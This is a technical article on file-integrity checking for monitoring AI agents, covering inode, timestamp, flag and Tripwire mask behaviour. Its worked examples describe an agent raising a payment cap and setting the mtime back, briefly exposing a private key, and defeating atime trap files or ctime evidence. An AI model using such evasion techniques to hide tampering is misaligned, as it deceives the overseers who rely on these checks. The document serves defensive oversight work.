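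If an agent switches a Git repository to another branch and back, Git replaces the files that differ between the branches. Their contents end up the same, but their inode numbers usually change. Restoring files from a backup has the same effect. FAT file systems don't store inode numbers, so Linux generates them, and they can change after a remount.

A matching inode number is weak evidence that nobody replaced the file. After a save moves `service.conf` from inode 501 to 502, the file system can reuse 501, and the next save may give the file its old number again.

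A changed inode number with an unchanged content hash is evidence that somebody replaced a file with an identical copy. The replacement can matter when other programs have the file open. If an agent replaces a log with a copy, the service that writes the log keeps writing to the old inode, which no longer has a name, so its new messages don't appear in the log that administrators read. The copy could still have the right contents, owner and mode when the check runs.

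Inode numbers are worth comparing on system programs, which change only during upgrades, but not on files that people edit or services recreate. AIDE's manual suggests a separate group of attributes for recreated files.

### Inode numbers in containers

Containers can also cause these changes, because many use an overlay file system, which makes two or more directory trees look like one. The lower tree holds the files from the container's image, and the container writes all its changes to the upper tree.

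When a program first modifies a file from the lower tree, the kernel copies the file to the upper tree and applies the change there. Brown explains in *Overlay Filesystem*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, that changing only the metadata triggers this "copy-up", as does opening the file for writing, even if nothing is written. The kernel copies the contents, owner, mode, mtime and extended attributes, but the copy is a new file with its own inode.

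Whether a checker sees a new inode number depends on where the trees are stored:

- If all of them are on the same underlying file system, the number stays the same. Container software often stores them this way.
- If they are on different file systems, the number also stays the same with the `xino` option on. The kernel then builds the visible number from the original inode number and an identifier for the file system, which it puts in the highest bits. The guarantee fails if the original number is so large that it already needs those bits.
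- If they are on different file systems and `xino` is off, the documentation warns that the number may change, even while the overlay stays mounted. The device number that a file reports can change too.

In the last case, the kernel tries to keep reporting an ordinary file's original number after a copy-up. The number is therefore less likely to change during one run, but restarting the container can still change it. A checker that needs to compare these numbers should take both recordings within the same mount.

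Copy-up can also separate two hard links. Suppose a file in the image has the names `a.conf` and `b.conf`, and an agent changes its contents through `a.conf`. Unless the overlay's "inode index" feature is on, `a.conf` now leads to the changed copy and `b.conf` still leads to the original. The new inode is an ordinary effect of the overlay, but a service that reads `b.conf` will miss updates made through `a.conf`. Protecting both paths, each with its own hash, lets an administrator notice the split.

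### Modification time

Writing to a file updates its mtime even if the new bytes match the old ones. In Thierry and Müller's tests, copying a file onto an existing one updated the existing file's mtime and ctime. A service that regenerates an identical configuration file at every start therefore changes the file's mtime each time, but not its content hash.

Ignoring a file's mtime usually weakens the fingerprint only slightly, because the hash already covers the contents. A matching mtime also isn't good evidence that nobody wrote to the file, since the owner can restore the earlier value.

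The exception is a file whose mtime affects what other programs do. The build program `make` compares mtimes to decide which files to rebuild. Suppose a developer fixes a security hole in a source file, and an agent then runs `touch` on the old compiled program, which updates its mtime without changing its contents. Because the compiled program now has a newer mtime than the source, `make` doesn't rebuild it, and the hole stays open. For compiled files, the mtime is therefore a state attribute, and the fingerprint should include it.

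Differences in timestamp precision can cause false alarms too. ext4, a common Linux file system, stores timestamps to the nanosecond, while HFS+, used on older Macs, stores them to the second. Thierry and Müller also found that the copying function behind the GNOME desktop's file manager preserves the mtime but truncates it to the microsecond. If a file's mtime is 09:00:00.123456789, its copy gets 09:00:00.123456000, and an exact comparison reports a difference. After a restore from a backup, a checker should compare timestamps only to the precision that both copies share.

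A directory's mtime changes when somebody adds, removes or renames an entry, but not when somebody writes to an existing file inside or changes that file's mode. An editor that saves by replacing the file therefore updates the directory's mtime, while one that writes to the existing file may not. Even viewing a file in Vim can change the directory's mtime without changing its list of names, because Vim normally creates a temporary swap file next to the file it opens and deletes it on closing.

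For most directories, comparing the list of names is better than comparing the mtime. However, comparing names won't detect a file that existed only during the run, such as a settings file that a service loaded before the agent deleted it. If that matters, the mtime is worth keeping as an evidence attribute, but only for directories where programs don't routinely create temporary files.

### Size and block count

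A regular file's size can't change unless its contents do, so checking the size adds no false alarms if the checker already compares the file's hash. Size changes do cause false alarms on files that are supposed to grow, such as logs, but a drop in size is still useful to detect because the log may have lost entries.

Directory sizes are less useful because they can change even when a directory ends up with the same entries. On ext4, a directory usually starts at 4,096 bytes and grows by whole blocks as it gains entries. If a program creates several hundred temporary files and then deletes them all, the directory may grow from 4,096 to 20,480 bytes and stay that size.

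The block count is the amount of disk space allocated to a file, which Linux reports in units of 512 bytes. Two files with the same contents can have very different counts. A 1 GiB file of zeros takes up 2,097,152 units if a program writes every zero to the disk. If the program leaves a "hole" instead, the file system allocates almost nothing and supplies the zeros when somebody reads the file. Copying a file can convert it from either form to the other.

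Allocation also depends on the file system. Some file systems compress data, and the Linux manual pages mention others that merge the partly filled last blocks of different files. XFS may reserve extra space for a growing file and release it later, so the block count can fall when no program is using the file.

Ignoring the block count does leave a gap. A program can reserve disk space for a file beyond its end without changing its size:

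`fallocate --keep-size --length 50G service.conf`

This command can use up 50 GiB of disk space without changing the contents, size or mode of `service.conf`. If the disk fills up, other services can no longer write their data. Checking free space on the whole disk is an easier way to find this than comparing the block count of every file.

### Flags that the file system sets by itself

Inode flags that record how a file system stores data can change during a harmless run. On ext4, the indexed-directory flag, `I`, may appear when an agent creates so many files that the directory outgrows a single block. The inline-data flag, `N`, disappears when a file grows too large to fit inside its inode.

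The `e` flag marks a file that uses extents, a compact way of recording which disk blocks belong to it. On a disk upgraded from the older ext3 file system, existing files may lack this flag. When an editor replaces one of these files, the new file has the flag.

The `N`, `I` and `e` flags don't affect who can use a file or what it contains. By default, AIDE also reports changes to the flags that `chattr` can't set, and its manual has an example setting, `VNIE`, that ignores four of them. That setting ignores too much, because `V` stands for verity and `E` for encryption, and the file system doesn't turn either off during normal use. An administrator who wants to ignore only routine changes should therefore exclude `N`, `I` and `e`, and keep checking `V` and `E`.

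### Trap files: the case for keeping access time

The atime is noisy, but Kim and Spafford argued against excluding it everywhere because it can show that someone has read a trap file. Trap files, which gave Tripwire its name, are files that nobody has a legitimate reason to read. For example, an administrator might put `old-passwords.txt` in a private directory, and a change in its atime would show that somebody had been snooping. No other attribute would reveal this, because reading a file doesn't alter its contents, mode, owner or size.

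They also doubted that one global filter on the checker's reports could remove the noise and still keep every interesting event. They preferred to choose which changes to report for each file. Under this approach, the mask includes the atime for trap files and omits it for almost all other files.

An atime trap shows that something read the file, but not which process. A backup program or a recursive search of the whole disk will also set it off. Listing the directory or calling `lstat` on the file won't, since neither reads the file's contents.

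Under `relatime`, the default mount option, a trap file's atime can stop recording reads just after the checker takes the baseline. If the checker hashes the file at 14:00, the atime becomes later than the mtime and ctime. No read changes it again until 14:00 the next day unless the file itself changes first, so an agent that reads the file at 14:10 does not change the atime.

The remedy is to give the trap an old atime after hashing it and to record that value in the baseline:

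`touch -a -d 2000-01-01 old-passwords.txt`

The command also sets the ctime to the current time, so the next read satisfies the `relatime` rule and updates the atime. Later reads on the same day may not update it, but one update is enough to show that the file has been read.

The trap file should belong to a different account from the one the agent uses. A file's owner can hide a read by opening the file with `O_NOATIME` or by setting the atime back afterward, but an account with only read permission can't do either.

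Several other settings defeat a trap completely:

- With `noatime`, reads never update the atime. The inode flag `A` has the same effect on a single file.
- On a read-only mount, the kernel doesn't record reads.
- In a container, reading a file that is still in the lower tree doesn't update its atime, which Brown lists as a departure from the POSIX standard. A trap that comes with the container's image therefore doesn't work. Creating it inside the running container puts it in the upper tree and avoids this problem.
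- Some systems don't support access times and, according to GNU, may report the mtime in their place.

These mount options apply separately to each mount of a file system. If an administrator mounts the same disk in two places, one with `strictatime` and the other with `noatime`, a program can read the trap through the `noatime` mount without changing its atime. The command `findmnt -o TARGET,VFS-OPTIONS` lists the options for every mount.

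The `lazytime` option doesn't affect an ordinary comparison. It keeps new timestamps in memory and delays writing them to disk, sometimes for 24 hours or more, but `lstat` still returns the current values. If the machine crashes before the kernel writes a new atime to disk, evidence of the read can be lost.

| Attribute | Cause of harmless change | What is lost by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| atime | A user, a backup program or the checker reads the file | Evidence that somebody read it; a trap file depends on this |
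| Inode number | An editor or service replaces the file; a container restarts | Evidence of replacement by an identical copy, which running programs may not notice |
| mtime of a file | A program writes the same contents again | Evidence of a rewrite; for compiled files, a change that can stop `make` from rebuilding them |
| mtime of a directory | A program creates and deletes a temporary file | Evidence of a file that existed only during the run |
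| Size of a file | A log grows | Evidence of lost log entries; nothing where the checker compares the hash |
| Size of a directory | The directory needed more blocks for temporary files | Very little if the fingerprint includes the list of names |
| Block count | Compression, holes or reserved space | Evidence that a program has reserved disk space without changing the file's size |
| Flags `I`, `N` and `e` | The file system changes how it stores the data | Nothing that affects access or contents |

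## Inode change time as evidence of tampering

If a program changes a protected file and then restores its contents and other metadata, the ctime may be the only value in the fingerprint that still differs. No ordinary system call can set the ctime to a chosen value, so a matching ctime is good evidence that nobody changed the file. Many harmless operations also update the ctime, so a different value is much weaker evidence of tampering.

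### Which operations update ctime

Under the POSIX rules in The Open Group's *General Concepts* (2024), a call that writes data or changes a file's status updates the relevant timestamps even if the data or status ends up the same. The system may delay the update but must finish it before `lstat` returns, so the delay doesn't affect a checker that uses `lstat`.

On ext4, changing a file's mode, owner, group, link count, inode flags or extended attributes, including ACLs, updates its ctime. Checking the ctime therefore covers nearly every attribute in the selection mask, even those the administrator forgot to list. Reading a file doesn't update its ctime, even when it updates the atime, so a checker can hash a whole disk without changing the ctimes.

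Two GNU manuals differ on whether renaming a file changes its ctime. The core utilities manual gives renaming as an example of an operation that changes the ctime and nothing else. According to the C library manual, renaming changes the times of the parent directories but not those of the file itself. Each can be right on some systems, because POSIX leaves the choice to the implementation, and the systems that Thierry and Müller tested did not all behave the same way. On ext4, renaming a file updates its ctime.

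Setting an attribute to the value it already has also updates the ctime. Dempsky (2011), in *Unclear explanation about when last file status change timestamp shall be updated*, asked the standard's editors whether this should happen when a program calls `utimensat`, which sets timestamps, but tells it to leave both timestamps unchanged. One argument in the discussion for updating the ctime was that it helps with auditing by showing when somebody with access last tried to modify the file. The argument against was that skipping the update is always faster. The editors kept the general rule but let systems skip the update for the call Dempsky described and for a `chown` call that specifies neither an owner nor a group.

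### Why no call sets ctime to a chosen value

The `utimensat` call accepts only two timestamps, the new atime and the new mtime. According to *utimensat(2)*, it also sets the ctime to the current time, even if the atime and mtime don't change.

Theodore Ts'o, a developer of ext4, explained the reason on the Linux kernel mailing list in March 2025. A file's ctime is by definition the time of the last change to anything in its inode, including the timestamps. A call that set the ctime to yesterday would change the inode today, so the new ctime would be wrong as soon as the call finished.

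Anyone who can write to a file can set its atime and mtime to the present, which also updates its ctime. A user other than the owner can therefore change the ctime without changing the contents, unless the file is immutable.

Linux developers have also opposed making the birth time (when the file system created the file) settable. In 2019 a developer proposed letting `utimensat` set it. Chinner (2019), in *Allow setting file birth time with utimensat()*, replied that the proposal confused the file system's internal record with the date when a user wrote a document. If one field can hold either, nobody can tell which it holds for a given file. He suggested storing the document's date in an extended attribute. The same reasoning applies to ctime, which is useful as evidence only while users can't set it.

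### What the "c" stands for

The confusion between change time and creation time dates back at least to 1979, when a comment beside the ctime field in the Version 7 Unix source code read "time created". Ts'o asked about this on the Unix Heritage Society mailing list after somebody on the kernel list claimed that ctime was originally the creation time and had since become nearly useless. He noted that the comment survived until 3BSD and became "change time" in 4.2BSD. Rob Pike, who worked on Unix at Bell Labs, remembered being confused by the comment and suggested that it might have been wrong.

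The code supports Pike's suggestion. Viro (2025) pointed out in *A syscall for changing birth time* that Version 6 inodes had only an atime and an mtime, and that `chmod` already updated the ctime in Version 7. The Version 7 manual describes the ctime as the time the inode or the file was last modified, which the system used to decide whether to back up the file.

This original purpose explains why ctime triggers so many needless alarms. A backup program should copy any file that might have changed, because an unnecessary copy only uses some disk space, whereas investigating an unnecessary tampering report takes up an administrator's time.

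People found the security use later. Farrow (2025), in the Unix Heritage Society discussion, recalled that attackers in the 1990s often replaced system programs with malicious versions and used `touch` to restore the mtime. Restoring the mtime updated the ctime, so the ctime was the more reliable sign of tampering. Ts'o (2025), in *When/how did ctime change from inode "creation" to "change" time?*, remembered an early computer game that checked the ctime of its save file to catch players who restored an old copy after their character died. He also wrote that Linux wouldn't change the meaning of ctime, which had been settled for more than four decades.

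### An edit with the mtime set back

Suppose an agent's account owns `limits.conf`, which caps payments at 500. The agent raises the cap to 900, which leaves the file's size unchanged, and then restores the original mtime.

| Time | Event | mtime | ctime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | An administrator edits the file | 09:00 | 09:00 |
| 10:00 | The checker takes the baseline | 09:00 | 09:00 |
| 10:20 | The agent changes 500 to 900 | 10:20 | 10:20 |
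| 10:21 | The agent sets the mtime back to 09:00 | 09:00 | 10:21 |
| 11:00 | The checker takes the second recording | 09:00 | 10:21 |

A checker that compares only size and mtime passes this file. The content hash detects the edit without the ctime. Together, the hash and the timestamps show that the contents changed after the baseline but the mtime didn't, so somebody almost certainly set the mtime back.

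The agent edited the file at 10:20 and reset its mtime at 10:21. The final ctime is 10:21 because a file has only one ctime, and each update overwrites the last. *02 Testing POSIX*, an account of the method behind Thierry and Müller's tests, describes the same effect in a single save, which can mark the timestamps for update two or three times but leaves only the most recent change visible.

### A mode changed and restored

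In the second case, the agent's account owns a private key, `deploy.key`, with mode 0600. The agent makes the key readable by everyone for four minutes.

| Time | Event | Mode | ctime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | An administrator installs the key | 0600 | 09:00 |
| 10:00 | The checker takes the baseline | 0600 | 09:00 |
| 10:20 | The agent changes the mode to 0644 | 0644 | 10:20 |
| 10:22 | Another user copies the key | 0644 | 10:20 |
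| 10:24 | The agent changes the mode back | 0600 | 10:24 |
| 11:00 | The checker takes the second recording | 0600 | 10:24 |

At 11:00, the contents, size, owner, group, mode and mtime all match the baseline. Every state attribute is the same, and the other user has the key. Only the ctime differs. (The atime may also show the copying, but few masks include it.)

Let $c_0$ and $c_1$ be the ctimes that the checker reads at times $t_0$ and $t_1$. If $c_1 \neq c_0$, either something changed the inode between $t_0$ and $t_1$ or the path now leads to a different inode. On a local file system with a correct clock, $c_1$ is the time of the last change, but it doesn't show how many changes came before it or when they began. Here the key could have been exposed at any time between 10:00 and 10:24, so an administrator should assume it was exposed for the full 24 minutes, even though the real exposure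 lasted four.

The checker should test whether the two values differ, not whether the second is later. The Linux kernel documentation's *Multigrain Timestamps* warns that timestamps can appear to go backward if the system clock jumps back, which can happen when a machine corrects its clock. A test for a later value would miss a change made just after such a correction.

If $c_1 = c_0$, an ordinary program on a local file system almost certainly didn't change the inode.

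A matching ctime doesn't prove that the path led to the same file throughout the run. Suppose the agent owns `/srv`. It renames `/srv/app` to `/srv/old`, creates a new `/srv/app` with its own settings file, waits for a service to load the settings, and then puts the original directory back. None of these steps changes the original settings file's inode, so its ctime still matches. The ctime of `/srv` has changed, but it also changes whenever somebody creates or deletes an entry there. Comparing directory ctimes is therefore practical only for directories whose entries rarely change.

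### What the tests found

Thierry and Müller tested whether real systems follow these rules. Their program recorded the clock immediately before and after each operation, then checked whether each of the file's timestamps fell between the two values. They ran it on several versions of four systems:

- Linux, with ext4 mounted so that every read updated the atime
- OpenBSD, with its FFS1 and FFS2 file systems
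- FreeBSD, with UFS2
- macOS 10.13.6, with HFS+

On all four systems, an ordinary user could set the mtime and atime to any value, but not the ctime. Setting either one changed the ctime to the current time. FreeBSD and macOS also let users set the birth time, which makes it worse evidence than ctime on those systems. In all 16 text editor cases, saving a file updated its ctime, whether the editor wrote to the existing file or replaced it.

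Thierry and Müller wrote 279 tests, 177 of them for behaviour that POSIX requires. No system passed every required test, although Linux came close. The failures included a test that set a mode to its existing value, which they regarded as an irrelevant edge case, and a macOS call that sometimes failed to change timestamps. Neither failure would hide a real change of mode.

Other systems can depart further from the standard. In 2024, bhaible reported in *utime() call does not bump a file's "change" time* that setting a file's times on Haiku, a small open-source operating system, left the ctime unchanged. On such a system, the agent's edit of `limits.conf` would still have moved the ctime to 10:20, because editing a file updates its ctime. The checker would miss only a program that reset the timestamps and did nothing else.

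In October 2025, the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, published *Breaking Time*, a study that tested four ways to forge timestamps on FAT32, ext3 and ext4. Two used ordinary file commands, one edited the file system's structures directly and one changed the system clock. The tests ran on isolated Ubuntu virtual machines, with a new file system for each method. The researcher compared raw disk contents and also hashed full disk images before and after each forgery to find traces elsewhere on the system.

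Ordinary commands could forge the atime and mtime on all three file systems, but they couldn't give a file on ext3 or ext4 a chosen ctime. Someone who controlled the raw disk or the system clock could, but both methods left other evidence. After direct edits to the disk, the raw disk and the running system showed different timestamps for the same file. After the clock changes, the system journal contained a file with the false date and an entry showing that clock synchronization had stopped. The clock tests also produced a difference between the live timestamps and the raw disk that the researcher couldn't fully explain, so that result needs repeating.

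Ts'o said that most of the Unix and Linux systems he had used still let the clock be set back arbitrarily, although SELinux can prevent it. He was replying to Farrow, who believed that systems no longer allowed this. On Linux, setting the clock or writing to the raw disk normally requires privileges that an ordinary account doesn't have. The ctime is therefore good evidence of tampering by an agent that runs under its own unprivileged account. It is poor evidence if the agent has root access, in which case the logs have to be on another machine.

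FAT32, which many USB drives use, has no field for the inode change time (ctime), so recent Linux kernels report the mtime instead. GNU's manual warns about this kind of emulation. If `limits.conf` were on a FAT32 drive, setting its mtime back to 09:00 would also change its reported ctime to 09:00.

### Harmless changes

Pythian's *Auditing files in Linux* describes how hard it can be to explain a single ctime. In 2014, the author noticed that the settings file `/etc/php.ini` on a server had an mtime from October 2012 and a ctime of 20:06 on 1 June 2014. Its mode and owner hadn't changed. The author first suspected a `chmod` command that set the mode to its existing value, and a test on another machine confirmed that this would update the ctime.

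A backup program, NetBackup, seems to have caused the change instead. The author set up Linux's audit system to log every access to the file. When the ctime changed again, on 6 July at 20:06, the log showed that NetBackup had called the function that sets a file's atime and mtime. Both changes happened on Sundays, exactly five weeks apart, which fits a scheduled backup. Some backup programs restore a file's atime after reading it, so that the backup doesn't look like ordinary use, and this updates the ctime.

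The ctime couldn't distinguish between these two explanations or rule out an intruder. It gave the time to look up in the audit log, and the log identified the program. An administrator who wants to investigate ctime differences therefore has to turn on auditing before the run.

Other harmless operations leave more clues in the fingerprint.

| Harmless cause | What else differs |
|---|---|
| A backup program restores the atime after reading | Nothing |
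| An installation script sets the mode or owner to its existing value | Nothing |
| A program makes a hard link to the file | The link count, until somebody removes the link |
| Somebody renames the file and then renames it back | The parent directory's mtime |
| An administrator reinstalls the same version of a package | Usually the inode number |
| An editor saves the same text | The mtime, and sometimes the inode number |

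In the first two rows, the fingerprint matches the one for `deploy.key` after its four minutes of exposure. Adding more attributes to the mask wouldn't help, because all of them match.

Shortening the time between the two recordings does help. Suppose an administrator protects $N$ files and each has a harmless ctime change once every $d$ days on average. Over a period of $T$ days, the expected number of false alarms is about

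$$\frac{N \, T}{d}$$

If each of 2,000 files changes once every 100 days, recordings made a week apart produce about 140 false alarms. If the checker takes the baseline just before a 30-minute run and the second recording just after it, the expected number is about 0.4. Real changes are less evenly spread because a backup or an upgrade touches thousands of files at once, so it is worth postponing scheduled backups and upgrades until the agent has finished.

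### Copies and restored files

Copying a file creates a new inode, and the new inode's ctime is the time of the copy. Programs such as `cp`, `tar` and `rsync` can give the copy the original's mtime, mode and owner, but not its ctime. After a restore from backup, every restored file therefore has a new ctime, even if its contents, mtime, mode and owner all match the original.

Comparing ctimes across two copies of a tree is pointless. Suppose an administrator fingerprints a project with 3,000 files, copies it into a fresh virtual machine for an agent, and fingerprints the copy after the run. All 3,000 ctimes will differ. The administrator can avoid this by taking the baseline from the copy, just before the agent starts.

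In a container with an overlay file system, a program can change a file's ctime by opening the file for writing, even if the program writes nothing, because copy-up copies the file to the writable layer. The same file can also have different ctimes in two containers built from the same image on different machines, because each machine unpacked the image at a different time.

### Granularity

A change can escape detection if the clock behind the timestamps is too coarse. POSIX allows a resolution as coarse as one second, which HFS+ uses. Thierry and Müller found that FreeBSD used microseconds by default.

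Suppose a file system has one-second timestamps, and the following happens within a single second:

1. A setup script creates `deploy.key` at 10:00:00.1.
2. The checker takes the baseline at 10:00:00.3.
3. The agent changes the mode to 0644 at 10:00:00.5.
4. The agent changes it back at 10:00:00.8.

The ctime is 10:00:00 throughout, so the fingerprint matches. This problem only affects files that changed just before the baseline, because any change to an older file moves its ctime to a new second. Waiting two seconds after setup before taking the baseline removes the problem.

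The nanosecond timestamps on ext4 are less precise than they look. Linux has traditionally taken the time from a coarse clock that advances once per tick of the kernel's timer. At 250 ticks per second, all changes within the same 4-millisecond interval get the same timestamp. A program would have to be very fast to benefit from this by accident, but a setup script that starts an agent immediately could come close.

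Multigrain timestamps close this gap. When a program reads a file's ctime or mtime, the kernel sets a spare bit in the inode to record the read. At the next change, if the bit is set and the coarse clock hasn't advanced, the kernel uses a more precise clock so that the new timestamp differs from the old one. Files whose timestamps aren't being read keep the coarse timestamps, which add less overhead.

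Multigrain timestamps suit a fingerprint well because the checker's own `lstat` call marks the file's timestamp as queried, so the first change after the baseline gets a different ctime even if it comes a microsecond later. The *History log of /linux/Documentation/filesystems/multigrain-ts.rst* shows that XFS, ext4, Btrfs and tmpfs gained the feature in Linux 6.13. On older kernels and other file systems, the short wait is still necessary.

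### Network file systems

On a network file system, the server usually sets the ctime and the client copies it. The Kernel Hackers Manual's *FILE_UPDATE_TIME(9)* (2024) notes that such file systems can skip the kernel's normal local update for this reason. The server's clock may be a few minutes ahead of the client's, so an administrator who searches the client's logs at the time given by the ctime may look in the wrong place. The clock difference doesn't affect a comparison of two ctimes from the same server.

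If the server sets the ctime, an agent with root access to the client can't affect it by changing the client's clock. Recent work on NFS, the standard network file system on Unix, has weakened this protection.

If only one client is using a file, an NFS server can grant it a write delegation, which lets the client hold changes in memory and send them later. With delegated timestamps, the client also tracks the file's times while it holds the delegation. *fs* (Layton, 2024), a change to the Linux kernel, added a way for the server to accept those times. In that version, the client sends an mtime but no ctime, and the server derives the ctime from the mtime. The server ignores the derived value if it is no later than the existing ctime, and uses the current time if the value is in the future.

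These limits protect the comparison. Suppose a file's ctime is 09:00 in the baseline and the client edits the file at 10:20. A dishonest client could make the server record a false ctime of 09:30, but it couldn't make the server record 09:00, so the ctime would still differ from the baseline.

The limits also broke Git, which saves a file's timestamps at checkout to detect later changes. The client gave Git a time before sending the data to the server. The server then stamped the file with its own, later time and rejected the client's earlier one, so Git's saved timestamps no longer matched and the file looked changed. In July, Layton (2025) proposed in *vfs* that the NFS server accept the client's ctime even if this moved the ctime backward.

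Neil Brown, another kernel developer, objected that programs can change the mtime, but ctime had always been reliable until then. He wanted the kernel to accept only values between the old ctime and the present. Layton shared his unease but replied that this restriction had broken Git. He thought it mostly harmless for ctime to move backward, because calling `stat` is almost the only thing other programs on the server can do with a delegated file without making the client give up the delegation.

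Brown then suggested leaving the server's timestamps unchanged while the client holds the delegation, so that the ctime wouldn't need to go backward. Two days later, Layton (2025), in *nfsd*, posted a patch that freezes the mtime and ctime in this way. The kernel has since adopted the freeze, which Kornievskaia (2026), in *nfsd*, describes as existing behaviour while correcting its effect on one copying operation. The details aren't settled, and on 2 September 2026 Layton (2026), in *fs/nfsd*, proposed further patches that would have the server accept a backdated timestamp from a client that holds a delegation.

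Some NFS servers let a client influence a file's ctime, but an ordinary program on the client has no system call for choosing it. The client's kernel keeps the timestamps that the server delegates, so forging one requires control of that kernel. Delegated timestamps are also a build option in Linux, and a configuration that Red Hat submitted for review disabled them.

The freeze matters even when nobody is dishonest, because a checker on the server that calls only `lstat` may read an old ctime while a client holds newer changes in memory. Opening the file to hash it makes the client return the delegation, so the checker should call `lstat` again after hashing. Stopping the agent and disconnecting the client before the second recording is safer still.

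### How to treat ctime in the mask

For most protected files, ctime is an evidence attribute. It doesn't affect who can use a file or what the file contains, so a difference by itself does no harm. It is worth recording for keys, configuration files and system programs on a local disk if the agent has no root access and the two recordings are close together in time. The checker should list files whose ctime alone differs separately from files with a changed state attribute, because a changed state attribute is enough to fail the run, while a ctime difference alone is a reason to check the audit log.

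Ctime counts as part of the protected state when the rule forbids touching the file at all, whatever the result. An archive of legal evidence might have such a rule, and so might a test that forbids an agent from changing permissions even temporarily. The rule is enforceable only if nothing else on the machine touches the files during the run, which usually requires a dedicated virtual machine with no scheduled backups. Otherwise, the agent will fail because of something another program did.

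Comparing ctime is useless between a tree and its copy, after a restore, on FAT32, and across containers with different overlays. It adds nothing for a log file, since every new line updates the ctime. On a machine where the agent controls the clock or the disk, a matching ctime proves nothing, although a difference may be worth investigating. Tripwire and AIDE both let an administrator leave ctime out of the mask for chosen files, so these cases don't require dropping ctime for every file.

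## How Tripwire chose what to ignore

The 1993 version of Tripwire let administrators choose which attributes to compare for each path. Kim and Spafford designed it this way because most files on a working machine are supposed to change. Services write to logs, programmers edit source code and people revise documents. A checker that reports all these changes makes the dangerous ones easy to overlook.

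Kim and Spafford rejected the alternative of reporting every difference and filtering the output afterwards. A filter that drops every content hash change because the logs change all day would also hide an intruder's replacement of the login program. A filter for the whole machine can also interfere with an unusual local policy, such as watching the access time of a single trap file. And if the filter is a separate program, an intruder can tamper with it.

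### The selection mask

Each entry in Tripwire's configuration file, `tw.config`, consists of a path and a selection mask. Tripwire compares the attributes listed after a plus sign in the mask and ignores those listed after a minus sign. Kim and Spafford's example is `+pinugsm12-a`.

| Flag | Attribute | A change that affects it |
|---|---|---|
| `p` | Permissions and other mode bits | Somebody runs `chmod 666` on a configuration file |
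| `i` | Inode number | Somebody replaces a file with an identical copy |
| `n` | Number of links | Somebody gives a private file a second name in a shared directory |
| `u` | Owner | Another account replaces the file |
| `g` | Group | Somebody gives a private file to a group that includes everyone |
| `s` | Size | A log loses entries |
| `m` | mtime | A program writes the same bytes again |
| `1`, `2` | Two hashes of the contents, by default MD5 and Snefru | Somebody edits a file without changing its size |
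| `a` | atime, which this mask ignores | Somebody reads the file |

A directory's mask applies to everything inside it, unless a file or subdirectory has its own entry. An exclamation mark before a path excludes it completely. An equals sign includes a directory but not its contents, which suits `/var/tmp`, where files come and go but the directory's permissions should stay the same.

During a check, Tripwire uses the masks stored in the baseline, not those in the current `tw.config` (Kim and Spafford, 1994, *Experiences with Tripwire*). An intruder therefore can't hide changes to `/etc/passwd` by editing `tw.config` to ignore them, unless they can also alter the baseline.

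### Templates for kinds of file

Writing a mask for every path would be tedious, so Tripwire's *tw.config* (1993) defines five templates:

- `R`, for read-only files, stands for `+pinugsm12-a` and is the default.
- `L`, for log files, stands for `+pinug-sam12`. It ignores the size, atime, mtime and hashes.
- `>`, for growing logs, works like `L` but ignores only increases in size, so it reports a log that shrinks.
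- `N` ignores nothing.
- `E` ignores every attribute.

Suppose `mail.log` grows from 40 to 52 kilobytes in a day, and somebody changes its mode from 0640 to 0644. With `R`, Tripwire reports the size, mtime, both hashes and the mode, and it would have reported the first four even without the `chmod`. With `L`, it reports only the mode. An administrator can also modify a template, as in `E+ug`, which compares only a file's owner and group.

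The 1993 documentation is inconsistent about ctime. It describes `R` as ignoring only the access time, but `R` doesn't include `c`, the flag for ctime. According to the comments in `tw.config`, `+pinugsm12-a` reports changes to the "creation timestamp", their name for ctime, though it doesn't include `c` either.

The log template, `L`, suggests that Tripwire ignored any flag omitted from a mask. Like the original `R`, `L` omits `c`, and every new line in a log updates its ctime. If Tripwire had still compared ctime, it would have reported every active log at every check. The original `R` therefore probably ignored ctime too, regardless of its description.

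Kim and Spafford wanted ctime compared on system programs. They wrote that, for files in `/bin`, a checker should report a change in any inode value except the access time. The mask `N-a` specifies this.

### What the report on /.rhosts shows

Kim and Spafford's sample report shows two differences in `/.rhosts`, a file that lists the remote accounts that can log in as root without a password.

| Attribute | Expected | Observed |
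|---|---|---|
| mtime | Tuesday 14 September 1993, 20:05:10 | Friday 17 September 1993, 13:46:43 |
| ctime | Tuesday 14 September 1993, 20:05:10 | Friday 17 September 1993, 13:46:43 |

The sample doesn't include the file's mask, so an attribute that isn't listed may be unchanged or may not have been checked. If the mask covered the size and hashes, as both `R` and `N` do, the file's contents match the baseline. If it covered the inode number, an editor probably didn't replace the file. If both were covered, the most likely explanation is that something rewrote the same bytes or ran `touch`. Either would set the mtime and ctime to the same second, whereas setting the mtime back would have left a later ctime.

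The report can't rule out a temporary change. An intruder could have added a line to `/.rhosts` on Thursday, logged in as root from another machine, and removed the line on Friday at 13:46:43. The contents would match, and the report would look the same.

Tripwire took the baseline no earlier than Tuesday at 20:05:10, because the baseline contains that ctime. The extra line could therefore have been there for at most about 66 hours after the baseline. An administrator should check the login records for that period, since the file's metadata doesn't identify who changed it. If somebody logged in as root, those records may be false too, unless there is a copy on another machine.

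### ReadOnly, Dynamic, Growing and Device

Later versions of Tripwire replaced the one-letter templates with named variables. Tripwire's *policyguide.txt*, which comes with the open-source version, gives their masks. The main ones compare the following attributes:

| Attribute | ReadOnly | Dynamic | Growing | Device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode, owner and group | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| File type, inode number and link count | yes | yes | yes | no |
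| Size | yes | no | only a decrease | yes |
| mtime and block count | yes | no | no | no |
| Hashes (CRC-32 and MD5) | yes | no | no | no |
| atime and ctime | no | no | no | no |

Two further variables, `IgnoreNone` and `IgnoreAll`, correspond to `N` and `E`. With `IgnoreAll`, Tripwire still reports that a file has appeared or disappeared.

The `ReadOnly` mask, `+pinugsmtdbCM`, leaves out ctime, and Tripwire's *twpolicy man page* confirms that Tripwire ignores any property the mask doesn't name. Linux Journal's *Predefined Tripwire Property Mask Variables* lists both `a` and `c` among the ignored properties. None of these sources gives a reason.

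Backups are a plausible reason. Mike (2002), in *Making tar not change ctime or atime*, complained on a Debian mailing list that `tar` could preserve a file's atime only by changing its ctime, and that Tripwire and AIDE "go nuts" when the ctime changes every day. A Solaris administrator who used Tripwire had the same problem with Backup Exec. According to *iNode Modification time changing*, a full backup could change the ctime of every file it covered. Newer versions could skip resetting the timestamps after reading, but then every atime would change.

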